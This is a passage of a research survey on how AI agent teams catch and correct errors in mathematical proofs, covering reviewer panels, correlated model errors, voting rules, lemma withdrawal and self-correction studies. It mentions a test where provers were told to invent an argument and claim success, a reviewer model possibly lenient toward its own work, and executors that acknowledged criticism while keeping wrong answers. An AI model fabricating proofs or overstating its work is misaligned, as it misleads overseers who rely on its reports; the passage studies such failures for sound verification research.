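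An earlier draft of the paper misstated the target for the sequence problem as x(14) ≠ 523 instead of x(14) = 523. A model supplied a sequence with x(14) = 0, and the draft labelled the answer correct. But the theorem concludes that x(14) ≠ 523, so this sequence agrees with the theorem and does not refute it. Lean could not have detected the misstated target. Li and colleagues thank a reader, Terry Ding, for pointing out an error in how they had formulated the target.

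### Faults that no case exposes

Counterexamples are no help against a bad proof of a true statement. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a Google Research harness whose reviewer agents try to refute each proposed strategy, proof plan and section of a proof. They look for counterexamples and boundary cases, but most of their other targets call for reading and reasoning:

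- steps that do not follow, or that rely on a stronger hypothesis than the author stated
- circular arguments and dependencies that the author did not declare
- theorems, computations or references that the author has misused
- a difference between the statement proved and the statement required
- missing assumptions or results that later sections need

Chang's Collatz paper includes case studies of two errors from the collaboration, a false "Gap Lemma" and a circular argument. A single counterexample could in principle refute the Gap Lemma. The lemmas in a circular argument, however, may all be true, and then no number of computed cases will expose the circularity. A reader can find it only by tracing which claims depend on which.

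The list makes the division look a little sharper than it is, because a proof of a true theorem may contain a false claim that a reviewer can test. Chang proves a theorem about odd numbers r for which 3r + 1 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The proof states that these are the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. But r = 1 leaves remainder 1, and 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, which is divisible by 4. The correct remainder is 3, which the paper gives a few pages earlier, and the theorem holds once the proof uses it. A reviewer could find this error by trying one number, but would have had no claim to test if the proof had left the step out.

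An argument also helps a reviewer decide what to compute. In the sparse polynomial case, the agents first found a doubtful lemma by reading, then looked for parameters that would break it. If they had tested parameters at random, without the idea that separately shrunken terms might fail to combine, they could easily have tried only values for which the lemma holds.

Lin and colleagues warn that failure to find a defect does not establish that a proof is correct, since the tests may have been weak. In their harness, one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a finished proof, however many reviews it has passed. This rule is right if the defect is real, but a defect supported only by argument may be a false alarm. The rule is therefore most useful when the reviewer can give a counterexample that others can recheck.

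### Does computing catch more errors than arguing?

No published study seems to have had the same model judge the same mathematical statements once by argument alone and once by working out cases. Barkallah and colleagues' prompts called for both methods. In the Fermat run, a reviewer blamed a false acceptance on arguing instead of computing, but this is a single episode.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves computer programs. Lin and colleagues ran Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 222 programming contest problems. When the agents could only reason about their programs, 213 passed the contests' hidden tests, and 218 passed when the agents could also run the programs on sample inputs and inputs the model generated. Failures fell from nine to four, a difference small enough that luck may account for part of it.

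Running a program also reveals problems that proofs don't have, such as code that does not compile or takes too long. Every program can be run on some input, but there may be nothing to compute for a lemma about infinite spaces, so the benefit could be smaller for proofs. It could also be larger, because the programming agents had already solved 96% of the problems by reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

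Reviewers tend to compute when a statement has manageable cases and to argue when it does not, so counting the errors each kind of review catches in ordinary projects would make computed checks look better partly because they were used on statements that were easier to test. A fair comparison would use statements already known to be true or false, give the same ones to both kinds of reviewer, and report the results for concrete and abstract statements separately.

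## When does adding reviewers catch more errors?

A harness can also send the same lemma to several reviewers. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a false lemma with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the second review catches four-fifths of the errors that got past the first. But reviewers often miss the same things. If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss the lemma is

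0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8,

which is 0.12 for ρ = 0.5. The second review then catches only two-fifths of what the first one missed, and for ρ = 1 it catches nothing new.

Adding reviewers can also increase false rejections. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a proof, and each wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs. If they err independently, a correct proof passes with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the panel rejects about 27% of correct proofs.

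The table compares this rule with two others, for reviewers with the same error rates. The last two columns assume that the three reviewers act as a single reviewer half the time and independently the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

| Panel accepts a proof if | Faulty proofs accepted (independent) | Correct proofs rejected (independent) | Faulty proofs accepted (correlated) | Correct proofs rejected (correlated) |
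|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only reviewer approves | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three approves | 49% | 0.1% | 34% | 5% |
| Two of three approve | 10% | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 27% | 10% | 19% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, requiring unanimous approval loses most of its benefit, and adding reviewers doesn't restore it. A panel of ten correlated reviewers who must all approve still accepts 10% of faulty proofs, but it now rejects 38% of correct ones.

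### Why reviewers miss the same errors

An and colleagues found that a model tends to accept its own argument when it reviews a proof in the same context where it wrote it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's tests of 14 open models without extended reasoning. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they corrected identical errors in text from elsewhere. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%.

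Reviewing in a fresh session has shown little measured benefit over reviewing in a shared one. *Cross-Context Review* compared the two on 30 documents with 150 known errors and reported that fresh sessions did better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data without one run of uncertain origin. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are right, fresh sessions reached 28.6% and shared ones 27.1%, a difference that chance could explain. In a related experiment, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62%. These documents were not proofs, so the effect on mathematical review could be larger or smaller.

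Separate calls to the same model have the same weaknesses, even though they don't share context. An and colleagues give this as the reason their early reviewer missed subtle flaws. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using agents in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma will go undetected if the prover and the reviewer both accept it.

Reviewers that use models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so mixing companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models,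 even when they came from different companies. Replacing two reviewers with stronger ones may therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

Shared training data is a likely cause of correlated errors, since all the large models learn from much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests three explanations: shared training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architectures. Some of that correlation would appear even among independent forecasters, because an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a large error.

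Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

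The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and those people disagreed on some items, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Whether a step in a proof follows is not ambiguous in this way. None of these studies measured the correlation between reviewers of proofs.

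### Reviewers with too many tasks

Reviewers can also differ in what they look for. An and colleagues repeatedly saw a reviewer miss critical problems when it had to check the problem statement, the citations, the logical structure and every step at once. QED therefore separates the structural review from the detailed one.

In the structural stage, the reviewer looks up each citation and checks that the source exists, that the title and authors match, that the exact statement appears at the cited location, and that the proof meets the statement's conditions. It also checks that the proof's subgoals form a tree with no loops or loose ends. In the detailed stage, a reviewer marks each assertion as pass, fail or uncertain.

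An and colleagues left out the citation check on two probability problems. In one attempt, a key step then relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes, which is the kind of citation the check is meant to catch. However, they did not compare one overloaded reviewer with two focused ones on the same proofs.

Experts agreed with all 17 of the GPT-5.5 reviewer's acceptances under the finished procedure. At 95% confidence, however, up to 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be faulty. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct, so the false-rejection rate is unknown.

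### Majority votes and single objections

Suppose a proof contains a subtle error that a model notices in 30% of its reviews. A majority vote of three independent reviews rejects the proof 22% of the time, which is worse than a single review. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, three reviews reject it 66% of the time and twelve reject it 99% of the time. A majority vote reinforces the more common verdict, which for a subtle error is that the proof is fine.

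Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested both rules on 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Adding reviews made almost no difference under majority voting, but steadily improved results when a single objection was enough to reject a proof.

The best version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions, this raised the share of faulty solutions caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

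Some of those rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues read a sample of solutions that the human graders had marked correct and the models had rejected.

| Model | Critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most objections from the three stronger models identified real problems, but nearly all of those from the small Qwen model were unfounded. With that model as a reviewer, a rule that lets any objection block a proof would reject good proofs. The people who judged the objections also developed the method, so an independent check would be useful.

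Catching more errors also led to better proofs when the prover received the objections. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without review, 17 with twelve reviews of the whole proof per round, and 22 when reviewers also checked smaller parts. Checking smaller parts as well used about 25% fewer tokens than the twelve full reviews. With six problems, a few lucky solutions could account for much of the difference. On one problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 under both kinds of review.

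### A panel that could not approve

A panel that requires unanimity can also fail because a single model call fails. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded the model calls in a harness they built at Berkeley to work on an open problem. In the problem, Alice sends Bob a message by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases part of the traffic in both directions. Earlier work had found a code that survives the erasure of 3/5 of the traffic and shown that no code survives 2/3. The exact threshold, α*, is unknown but lies in this range.

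The researchers ran the harness three times, with a different model as the prover each time. A coordinator sent the review panel only the attempts that were presented as solutions to the problem.

| Prover | Hours | Cost | Attempts | Attempts sent to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | $3,517 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | $1,947 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | $229 | 15 | 2 |

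The same three models formed the panel, and all three had to approve an attempt. The harness recorded a failed call or an unreadable reply as a lack of approval. This kept unreviewed proofs from passing, but it also made technical faults look like mathematical objections.

In 10 of the 12 panel reviews, the Claude reviewer gave no usable verdict. The harness could not read its reply in eight of them, and the call returned an error in the other two. The panel could not have approved any of those ten attempts, even a perfect one. Nothing alerted the operators, because the runs finished normally and the stored result looked like a unanimous rejection. Xu and colleagues suspect that the harness had trouble extracting a verdict from Claude's long replies, but they have not confirmed this.

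Much rarer failures would still matter. If each of three calls fails 5% of the time, a panel that requires unanimity blocks 14% of correct proofs because of failed calls alone. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately and reporting an error whenever a panel's result includes one. The harness could then repeat the call. Kohli replaced unreadable replies with random labels. This does little harm when such replies make up less than 0.1% of a large sample, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to accept a lemma.

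The Gemini reviewer approved three attempts that the GPT reviewer rejected, all of which claimed that α* = 2/3. Gemini described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". No other reviewer approved anything, so a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times.

The data from Xu and colleagues do not quite establish their conclusion that using different models was essential. No expert has ruled on the three attempts. The researchers also did not repeat the reviews with a single model, so a second Gemini review might have found the same faults as GPT. At least one of the three attempts came from the run in which Gemini was the prover, because only two attempts from the other runs went to the panel. Gemini may therefore have been lenient towards its own work. Twelve reviews of attempts at one problem are also too few to estimate how often such disagreements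 occur.

### Corrections stored as lemmas

The harness also kept a library of lemmas that provers in all three runs could search. After each attempt, a model collected every lemma stated and proved in the attempt or in its reviews. The panel had approved nothing, so every review was a critique of a rejected attempt. These critiques supplied 24 of the 93 lemmas added during the runs.

One critique corrected a proof that had solved p = 1/2 − p/8 and obtained 5/8 instead of 4/9. The library stored this correction as a lemma. The arithmetic is right, but the equation came from an argument that the reviewer was refuting, and the entry omitted this context. A prover that retrieved it could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about α*. Other entries were true but useless, such as the observation that p is greater than 3/5 when it lies between 3/5 and 4/5.

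Provers did receive these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers that the library returned, 174 cited at least one. Nearly all of those 174 answers went to the GPT run, which had produced no critiques of its own because none of its attempts reached the panel. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the runs without the lemmas, which they would have to do to find out whether the lemmas misled any prover.

Critiques supplied 26% of the lemmas, but this share does not measure the error rate. The other 69 lemmas came from proofs that the panel had not approved either, and some of them may be false. Still, the model that collected lemmas handled bad proofs better than it handled critiques. In eight attempts, a test instruction told the prover to invent an argument and claim success. The model took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt.

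The simplest remedy is to stop collecting lemmas from reviews, although this also discards any useful ones. Alternatively, Xu and colleagues propose labelling each lemma with its role, for example that a reviewer established it while refuting a particular attempt. The harness already recorded where each lemma came from but did not use this information when adding the lemma to the library.

### A debate between five agents

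Reviewers on a panel usually work separately, but they can also read one another's arguments and change their verdicts. *When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents AEGIS-D, in which five agents debate whether a proposed answer to a hard competition problem is correct. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The two papers share three authors, and their test sets and main results match.

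In that account, all five agents are copies of GPT-5.2 with different instructions. One checks the algebra and another checks whether the theorems apply. A third solves the problem independently, a fourth examines boundary cases, and the fifth checks the answer numerically or symbolically. Each agent records whether the evidence supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient. The last option lets an uncertain agent abstain instead of counting against the answer.

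The debate lasts up to five rounds. In each round, the agents see the current vote and the main disagreements, and each must respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new check. A unanimous vote can end the debate after two rounds. The system accepts the answer only if at least three agents have found evidence for it, so an answer can fail even if no agent has refuted it.

The test used 58 problems, each with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones. The table gives averages over three runs.

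| | One GPT-5.2 judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct (precision) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every answer judged correctly (of 58) | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The debate still rejected 36% of the correct answers, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to solutions that were hard to check, mistaken objections and mixed evidence. The single judge rejected even more correct answers, so the debate did better on both kinds of error. However, the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one.

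About 30% of the candidates in this test were correct. If only 5% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 61% for the debate and 13% for the single judge. The test also counted correct answers as correct even if the reasoning behind them was flawed, so it does not show how well the agents would find gaps in a proof.

Some of the improvement comes from checking more often. Sun and colleagues report that most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances comes from requiring positive evidence and giving the agents different roles. Different instructions can apparently make copies of one model more useful to one another. But neither feature requires the agents to exchange arguments, so it is unclear how much the debate adds. Showing agents the current vote could make their errors more alike if some follow the majority.

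### Choosing a rule

No published study seems to have compared all these rules on the same proofs with the same number of model calls, but the error rates in the first table can be used to estimate how many more true lemmas a stricter vote rejects. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 lemmas, of which 200 are false. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 21 false lemmas and rejects 22 true ones, while requiring unanimous approval passes about 2 false lemmas and rejects 217 true ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote passes 30 false lemmas and rejects 51 true ones, while requiring unanimous approval passes 21 false lemmas and rejects 148 true ones.

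In both cases, requiring unanimous approval rejects about ten more true lemmas for each additional false one it catches. That tradeoff is usually bad for a formal project but may be good for an informal one. Accepting a lemma on any one approval lets through too many false ones for either kind of project, but it rejects very few correct ones, so it can be useful for an early screening that removes only hopeless attempts.

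## What happens to a proof once an error in it is found?

A correct objection improves a proof only if an agent acts on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two ways of organising a team of agents. The team whose reviewer was more often right acted on fewer of the reviewer's objections and solved fewer problems.

### Objections that change nothing

The agents worked on 4,181 competition problems with known final answers. One team was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, an executor proposed an answer, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In the other team, three agents held a discussion, sharing a transcript and a current answer. Any of them could propose a replacement, and all three had to approve an answer before the team submitted it. Every agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A separate call to that model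 compared answers with the known ones, and a team that submitted a wrong answer could try again.

The table counts a request for revision as justified if the answer under review was wrong.

| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for revision that were justified | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Justified requests that led to a different answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Justified requests that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
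| Unjustified requests that left the answer correct | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but the executor kept the same wrong answer after two-thirds of the justified requests. On one problem, the reviewer proposed a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. A request counts as justified whenever the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer gave a bad reason, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in the tests by Kong and colleagues. An executor that receives a bad argument against a wrong answer may recognize that the argument is bad and keep the answer.

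Ignored objections also explain only part of the difference in repairs. When the pipeline changed a wrong answer after a request, the new answer was right about 15% of the time (5.1/33.6), compared with 31% in the discussion. If the pipeline had changed its answers as often as the discussion did, with the same 15% success rate, about 14% of justified requests would have led to a correct answer, which is still half the discussion's rate.

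Acting on most objections spoils some correct answers, because some of the objections are wrong. Out of every 100 requests for revision, the pipeline repaired about 4 wrong answers and spoiled 1 correct one, while the discussion repaired about 18 and spoiled 10. If the discussion's requests had been justified as often as the pipeline's and its other rates had stayed the same, it would have repaired about 25 and spoiled 4. Accurate reviewing therefore matters more in a team that acts on most objections.

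### What caused the difference?

The pipeline and the discussion differ in the agents' roles, in what each agent sees and in who must approve an answer, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences mattered. Yang and colleagues therefore changed how criticism reached the executor while keeping the model, the reviewer and the number of retries fixed.

| Version of the pipeline | Justified requests that led to a different answer | Problems solved |
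|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Executor must acknowledge the criticism | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Criticism placed directly in the executor's working context | 22.7% | 86.3% |

The team solved about 110 fewer problems when the executor was required to acknowledge criticism. The executor could satisfy this instruction by acknowledging the criticism in words and leaving its answer unchanged. The instruction was the only planned change, so there is fairly good evidence that it caused the drop, at least with this model and this wording.

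The third version is harder to interpret. It solved more problems than the original pipeline, even though the executor changed its answer after a smaller share of justified requests. Yang and colleagues mainly compare it with the version that required an acknowledgement, which it beat on both measures. They call their evidence that direct presentation helps "directional rather than causal". The experiment also does not show that acting on more objections made the discussion more successful.

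Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test, on 835 problems, using a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, for all the agents. The pipeline's requests were again justified more often (88% against 72%), and it again acted on a smaller share of the justified ones (9% against 74%). But this time the pipeline solved more problems, so acting on a smaller share of justified requests does not necessarily lead to a worse result.

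Grading errors make the main comparison somewhat less certain. When Yang and colleagues had two other models regrade the submitted answers, any two graders disagreed on 3–6% of them, and the teams' solve rates differ by only four percentage points. However, random grading errors would not favour one team, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

None of these problems asked for a proof. An agent can repair a proof without changing the theorem it proves, so a similar study of proofs would have to compare the arguments before and after each review.

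### Withdrawing a lemma

Once a team accepts that a lemma is false, it has to find out what else the error affects. Take a theorem, T, about right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, such as the one with sides 5, 12 and 13. It says that at most one of the two shorter sides is prime, and that if this prime is greater than 3, the other shorter side is a multiple of 12. Suppose a team of agents has proposed these intermediate statements:

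- L1: 3 divides p² − 1 for every prime p other than 3.
- L2: 8 divides p² − 1 for every prime p.
- L3: No perfect square leaves remainder 2 on division by 8.
- A: 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3.
- B: The sum of the squares of two primes is never a perfect square.

A uses L1 and L2, because a number divisible by both 3 and 8 is a multiple of 24. B uses L2 and L3, because if p² and q² each leave remainder 1 on division by 8, their sum leaves remainder 2 and so cannot be a square.

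T uses A and B. By Pythagoras's theorem, B rules out a triangle in which both shorter sides are prime. Now let one shorter side be a prime p, the other b and the longest side c. Then

(c − b)(c + b) = p².

The two factors are different, so they must be 1 and p², which gives b = (p² − 1)/2. By A, this is a multiple of 12 if p is greater than 3.

A reviewer tries p = 2 in L2 and gets 2² − 1 = 3, which 8 does not divide, so L2 is false. The team follows the arrows of the dependency graph backwards from L2 to A and B, and from them to T. It suspends all three, meaning it no longer treats them as proved but does not treat them as false either. L1 and L3 stand because neither relies on L2.

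Before repairing anything, the reviewer can try the same counterexample on the suspended statements. A applies only to primes greater than 3, so p = 2 cannot refute it. In B, taking both primes to be 2 gives 4 + 4 = 8, which is not a square. This quick check would have saved the team from trying to repair a statement that the same case also refutes.

The team then replaces L2 with a weaker lemma, L2′, which also assumes that p is odd. L2′ is true because 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. Every prime greater than 3 is odd, so A's proof works again once it cites L2′.

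B also covers the prime 2, so L2′ is not enough. If one of the primes is 2 and the other is q, their squares add up to q² + 4. The next square after q² is

(q + 1)² = q² + 2q + 1,

which is at least q² + 5 because q is at least 2. The sum therefore lies strictly between two consecutive squares and cannot be one itself. L2′ and L3 still deal with two odd primes, so B is proved again.

| Statement | After the refutation of L2 | After the proof of L2′ | After the new argument for B |
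|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| A | Suspended | Proved | Proved |
| B | Suspended | Suspended | Proved |
| T | Suspended | Suspended | Proved |

Nobody has to recheck the argument for T, because it relies on the statements of A and B, not on their proofs. They would have to recheck it if an agent had repaired B by restricting it to odd primes, since weakening a statement can create work in every proof that uses it. The new version of B would follow at once from L2′ and L3, but the proof of T would have a gap because it would no longer cover a triangle with a shorter side of length 2.

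### Recording a withdrawal

In a project with thousands of statements, the harness needs to keep track of all this. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that works on conjectures by translating them into other areas of mathematics. The system stores mathematical claims in one graph and the agents' tasks in another, because an agent can finish a task, such as running a search, without establishing any claim.

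Each claim has an exact statement, a list of assumptions, a version and the evidence for it. If an agent changes the statement, the graph gets a new version of the claim, and the old evidence stays with the old version. In the triangle example, a review that had passed L2 would not count in favour of L2′.

For a claim that rests on several others, EULER also keeps a coverage table. Each row lists one part of the claim's range, the result that covers it, any difference in assumptions, the record of its verification and anything still open. The repaired B would have one row for two odd primes and another for pairs that include 2. If a later review found a mistake in the argument for pairs that include 2, the table would identify B and show that the row for two odd primes was unaffected.

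When EULER withdraws a claim, it records which claim and version failed, why, and which part of the graph the failure affects. The withdrawal then spreads to claims that depend on the failed one. If a translation is wrong for some objects, EULER withdraws conclusions about the original problem that used the translation, but theorems proved within the other area remain available. If a theorem's assumptions change, the system rechecks only the translations that depend on that version. A later repair adds new records and leaves the old ones in place. The agents that propose claims cannot change a claim's status, so a central component does this using the verification records.

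Ren also wants records of failure to be narrow. In one project, agents worked on the Zhao conjecture, which is about sequences of elements from a finite group. Their first encoding treated equal elements at different positions as the same, so translating a sequence into the encoding and back lost information. It is useful to record that this encoding merges repeated elements. Recording instead that encoding does not work would have discouraged the next attempt, in which the agents gave each position its own index and found a counterexample to the conjecture. A second program checked all the relevant cases, and a human reviewer confirmed the counterexample against the original statement. The Berkeley harness that stored critiques as lemmas lost this kind of context.

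The experiments support EULER's early tests more than the withdrawal procedure. On 120 recent conjectures, the system produced 10 proofs and 3 refutations. The early tests, which reject bad translations before a long search, reduced incorrect conclusions from 9 to 3. This reduction came from preventing errors rather than tracing their consequences afterwards.

A record of which lemmas each proof depends on may be incomplete. If an agent uses a lemma in a prose proof without citing it, and the lemma is later withdrawn, the record will not show that the proof is affected. Lean avoids this problem for formal proofs, because a program can extract the lemmas that each proof uses.

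### A disproof that led to a revision

Prove2Me limits the effects of a false statement differently, by forbidding edits. According to Chen and colleagues, the disproof of gotsman_linial in the Sensitivity Conjecture project prompted the agent whose proof relied on it to post a revised statement, gotsman_linial_with_zero. The name suggests that the missing boundary condition concerned the value zero. The platform treats the revision as a separate statement that a proof must import explicitly, so nothing that relied on the old version can silently start to rely on the new one.

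Here the author acted on the criticism, and the platform's design gave it little choice. Lean had checked the disproof, so the author could not dismiss it as a reviewer's mistake, and keeping the old statement would have left the branch unfinished for good. The executor in Yang and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, could disregard an objection and still have its answer submitted. However, Chen and colleagues chose this one episode as an illustration, and they don't report how many disproofs on the platform led to a repair.

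### Repairing a proof or starting again

An agent that learns of an error in its proof can repair the proof or discard it and write a new one. Repair keeps the parts that work, but it also keeps the plan, which is a disadvantage if the plan is flawed.

A simple example shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose 30% of first drafts follow a workable plan. Such a draft has a 20% chance of already being a complete proof, and if it isn't, each correction has a 50% chance of completing it. A draft with a bad plan never becomes a proof, however often the agent corrects it. The table gives the probability of finding a proof if each draft and each correction takes one model call.

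| Strategy | Up to 4 calls | Up to 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep correcting the first draft | 27% | 30% |
| Write a new draft every time | 22% | 92% |
| Write a new draft after every three corrections | 27% | 96% |

Correcting a draft works better than starting again when the agent has only a few calls. With many calls, an agent that never abandons its first draft does badly, because it cannot fix 70% of first drafts. Combining the two strategies works best in this example, although other numbers could favour new drafts throughout.

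*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares correcting a proof with restarting it on 672 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The paper's model, also called Pythagoras-Prover, writes a new Lean proof on each attempt. An earlier model, Goedel-Prover-V2, can also revise each proof twice using Lean's error messages.

| Model and strategy | Fresh attempts per problem | Problems solved |
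|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, no corrections | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with corrections | 32 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with corrections | 184 | 86 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, no corrections | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, no corrections | 64 | 59 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, no corrections | 1,024 | 88 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, no corrections | 2,048 | 93 |

At 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 14 more problems with corrections than without them. But going by the average lengths that Leang and colleagues report, an attempt with two corrections produces more than three times as much text as an attempt with none.

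A correction also requires the model to process the failed proof. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so Leang and colleagues estimate the work of generating a tokens after an input of m tokens as

ma + a(a + 1)/2.

On this measure, 1,024 restarts with Pythagoras-Prover took about 5% less work than 184 corrected attempts with Goedel-Prover-V2. The restarts solved 88 problems and the corrected attempts solved 86. The measure doesn't account for differences in hardware, model size and software, and a lead of two problems is too small to show that either strategy is better. The two models were also trained differently, so even a large lead would not have shown that restarting caused it.

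Goedel-Prover-V2's results on MiniF2F, an easier set of problems, avoid the second difficulty because the model stays the same. Corrections raised the larger version's success rate from 88.1% to 90.4% with 32 attempts, but only from 91.8% to 92.6% with 1,024. The smaller gain fits the idea that corrections matter less when an agent can start over many times, but it may also reflect how few problems were left to solve.

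Leang and colleagues illustrate the danger of correction with a problem from the 1966 Putnam competition. The sequence 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and so on lists the positive whole numbers that are not squares. The task is to prove that its nth term is n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest whole number. For n = 3, the root is about 1.73, which rounds to 2, so the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5, which matches the third term.

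Goedel-Prover-V2 reportedly kept returning to a logically incorrect chain of lemmas when it corrected its proof, while independent restarts found a valid proof with the same computing budget. One of the two published failed attempts is an induction from n to n + 1 that has the placeholder "sorry" instead of the steps showing when the rounded root increases. The other handles n up to 16 separately, then tries to derive a contradiction by assuming n is greater than 16. This cannot work because the sequence is infinite, so n can be greater than 16.

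Both attempts lack an argument about the rounding. The square root of n rounds to k exactly when n lies between k² − k + 1 and k² + k. For those values, n + k runs from k² + 1 to k² + 2k, which covers all the whole numbers between k² and the next square, (k + 1)². Taking k = 1, 2, 3 and so on produces every non-square in order, which proves the theorem.

The two printed attempts don't look much alike, so they are weak evidence that correction preserved a particular chain of lemmas. They do show that a model can revise a proof extensively without supplying the idea the proof needs. Lean's error messages show where a proof fails, but an agent may still have to work out that the plan is wrong.

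An agent with a dependency graph can repair some parts of a proof and discard others. In the triangle example, it could discard its argument for B and write a new one, while keeping L1, L3 and the repaired A. If several new attempts to prove B also failed, the agent would next question whether T needs B at all.

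## How much error correction comes from training?

In 2023, language models that reread their own reasoning tended to make their answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. Llama 2 dropped from 62% to 36.5%.

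Earlier papers had reported improvements, but their experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 84.3% because the model never had the chance to change a correct answer. Without the answer key, it made more correct answers wrong than it fixed. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Having copies of a model criticise one another didn't solve the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds got 83% of the problems right, while a majority vote over the same number of separate answers got 88.2%.

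The picture is now more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a similar test on 29 open-weight models. A second attempt lowered accuracy on grade-school problems for 10 of 28 models, and on reading-comprehension questions for 20 of 28. If A is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and h the share of correct answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

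(1 − A)r − Ah.

The more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of correct answers it can change to wrong ones before revision lowers its accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27% of its wrong answers to the grade-school problems and changed only 2.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell slightly, because it had started with 1,220 correct answers and only 99 wrong ones. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 made 4.2% of its correct answers wrong, but its accuracy rose 6.5 points because it started at about 80% and corrected nearly half of its errors.

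Since 2023, researchers have also begun training models specifically to correct themselves. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports that models without such training lost accuracy in every comparison when asked to reflect, and that rewarding a model for successfully correcting its own attempts worked much better. Training a model on examples of good corrections is less reliable. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises two problems Kumar and colleagues found with this approach in 2024. The model may learn to fix the errors in the examples but not its own, or it may learn to write a good first answer and then leave it alone. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, rewarding models through reinforcement learning also failed to produce self-correction in Korean when the models reasoned poorly in Korean before this training.

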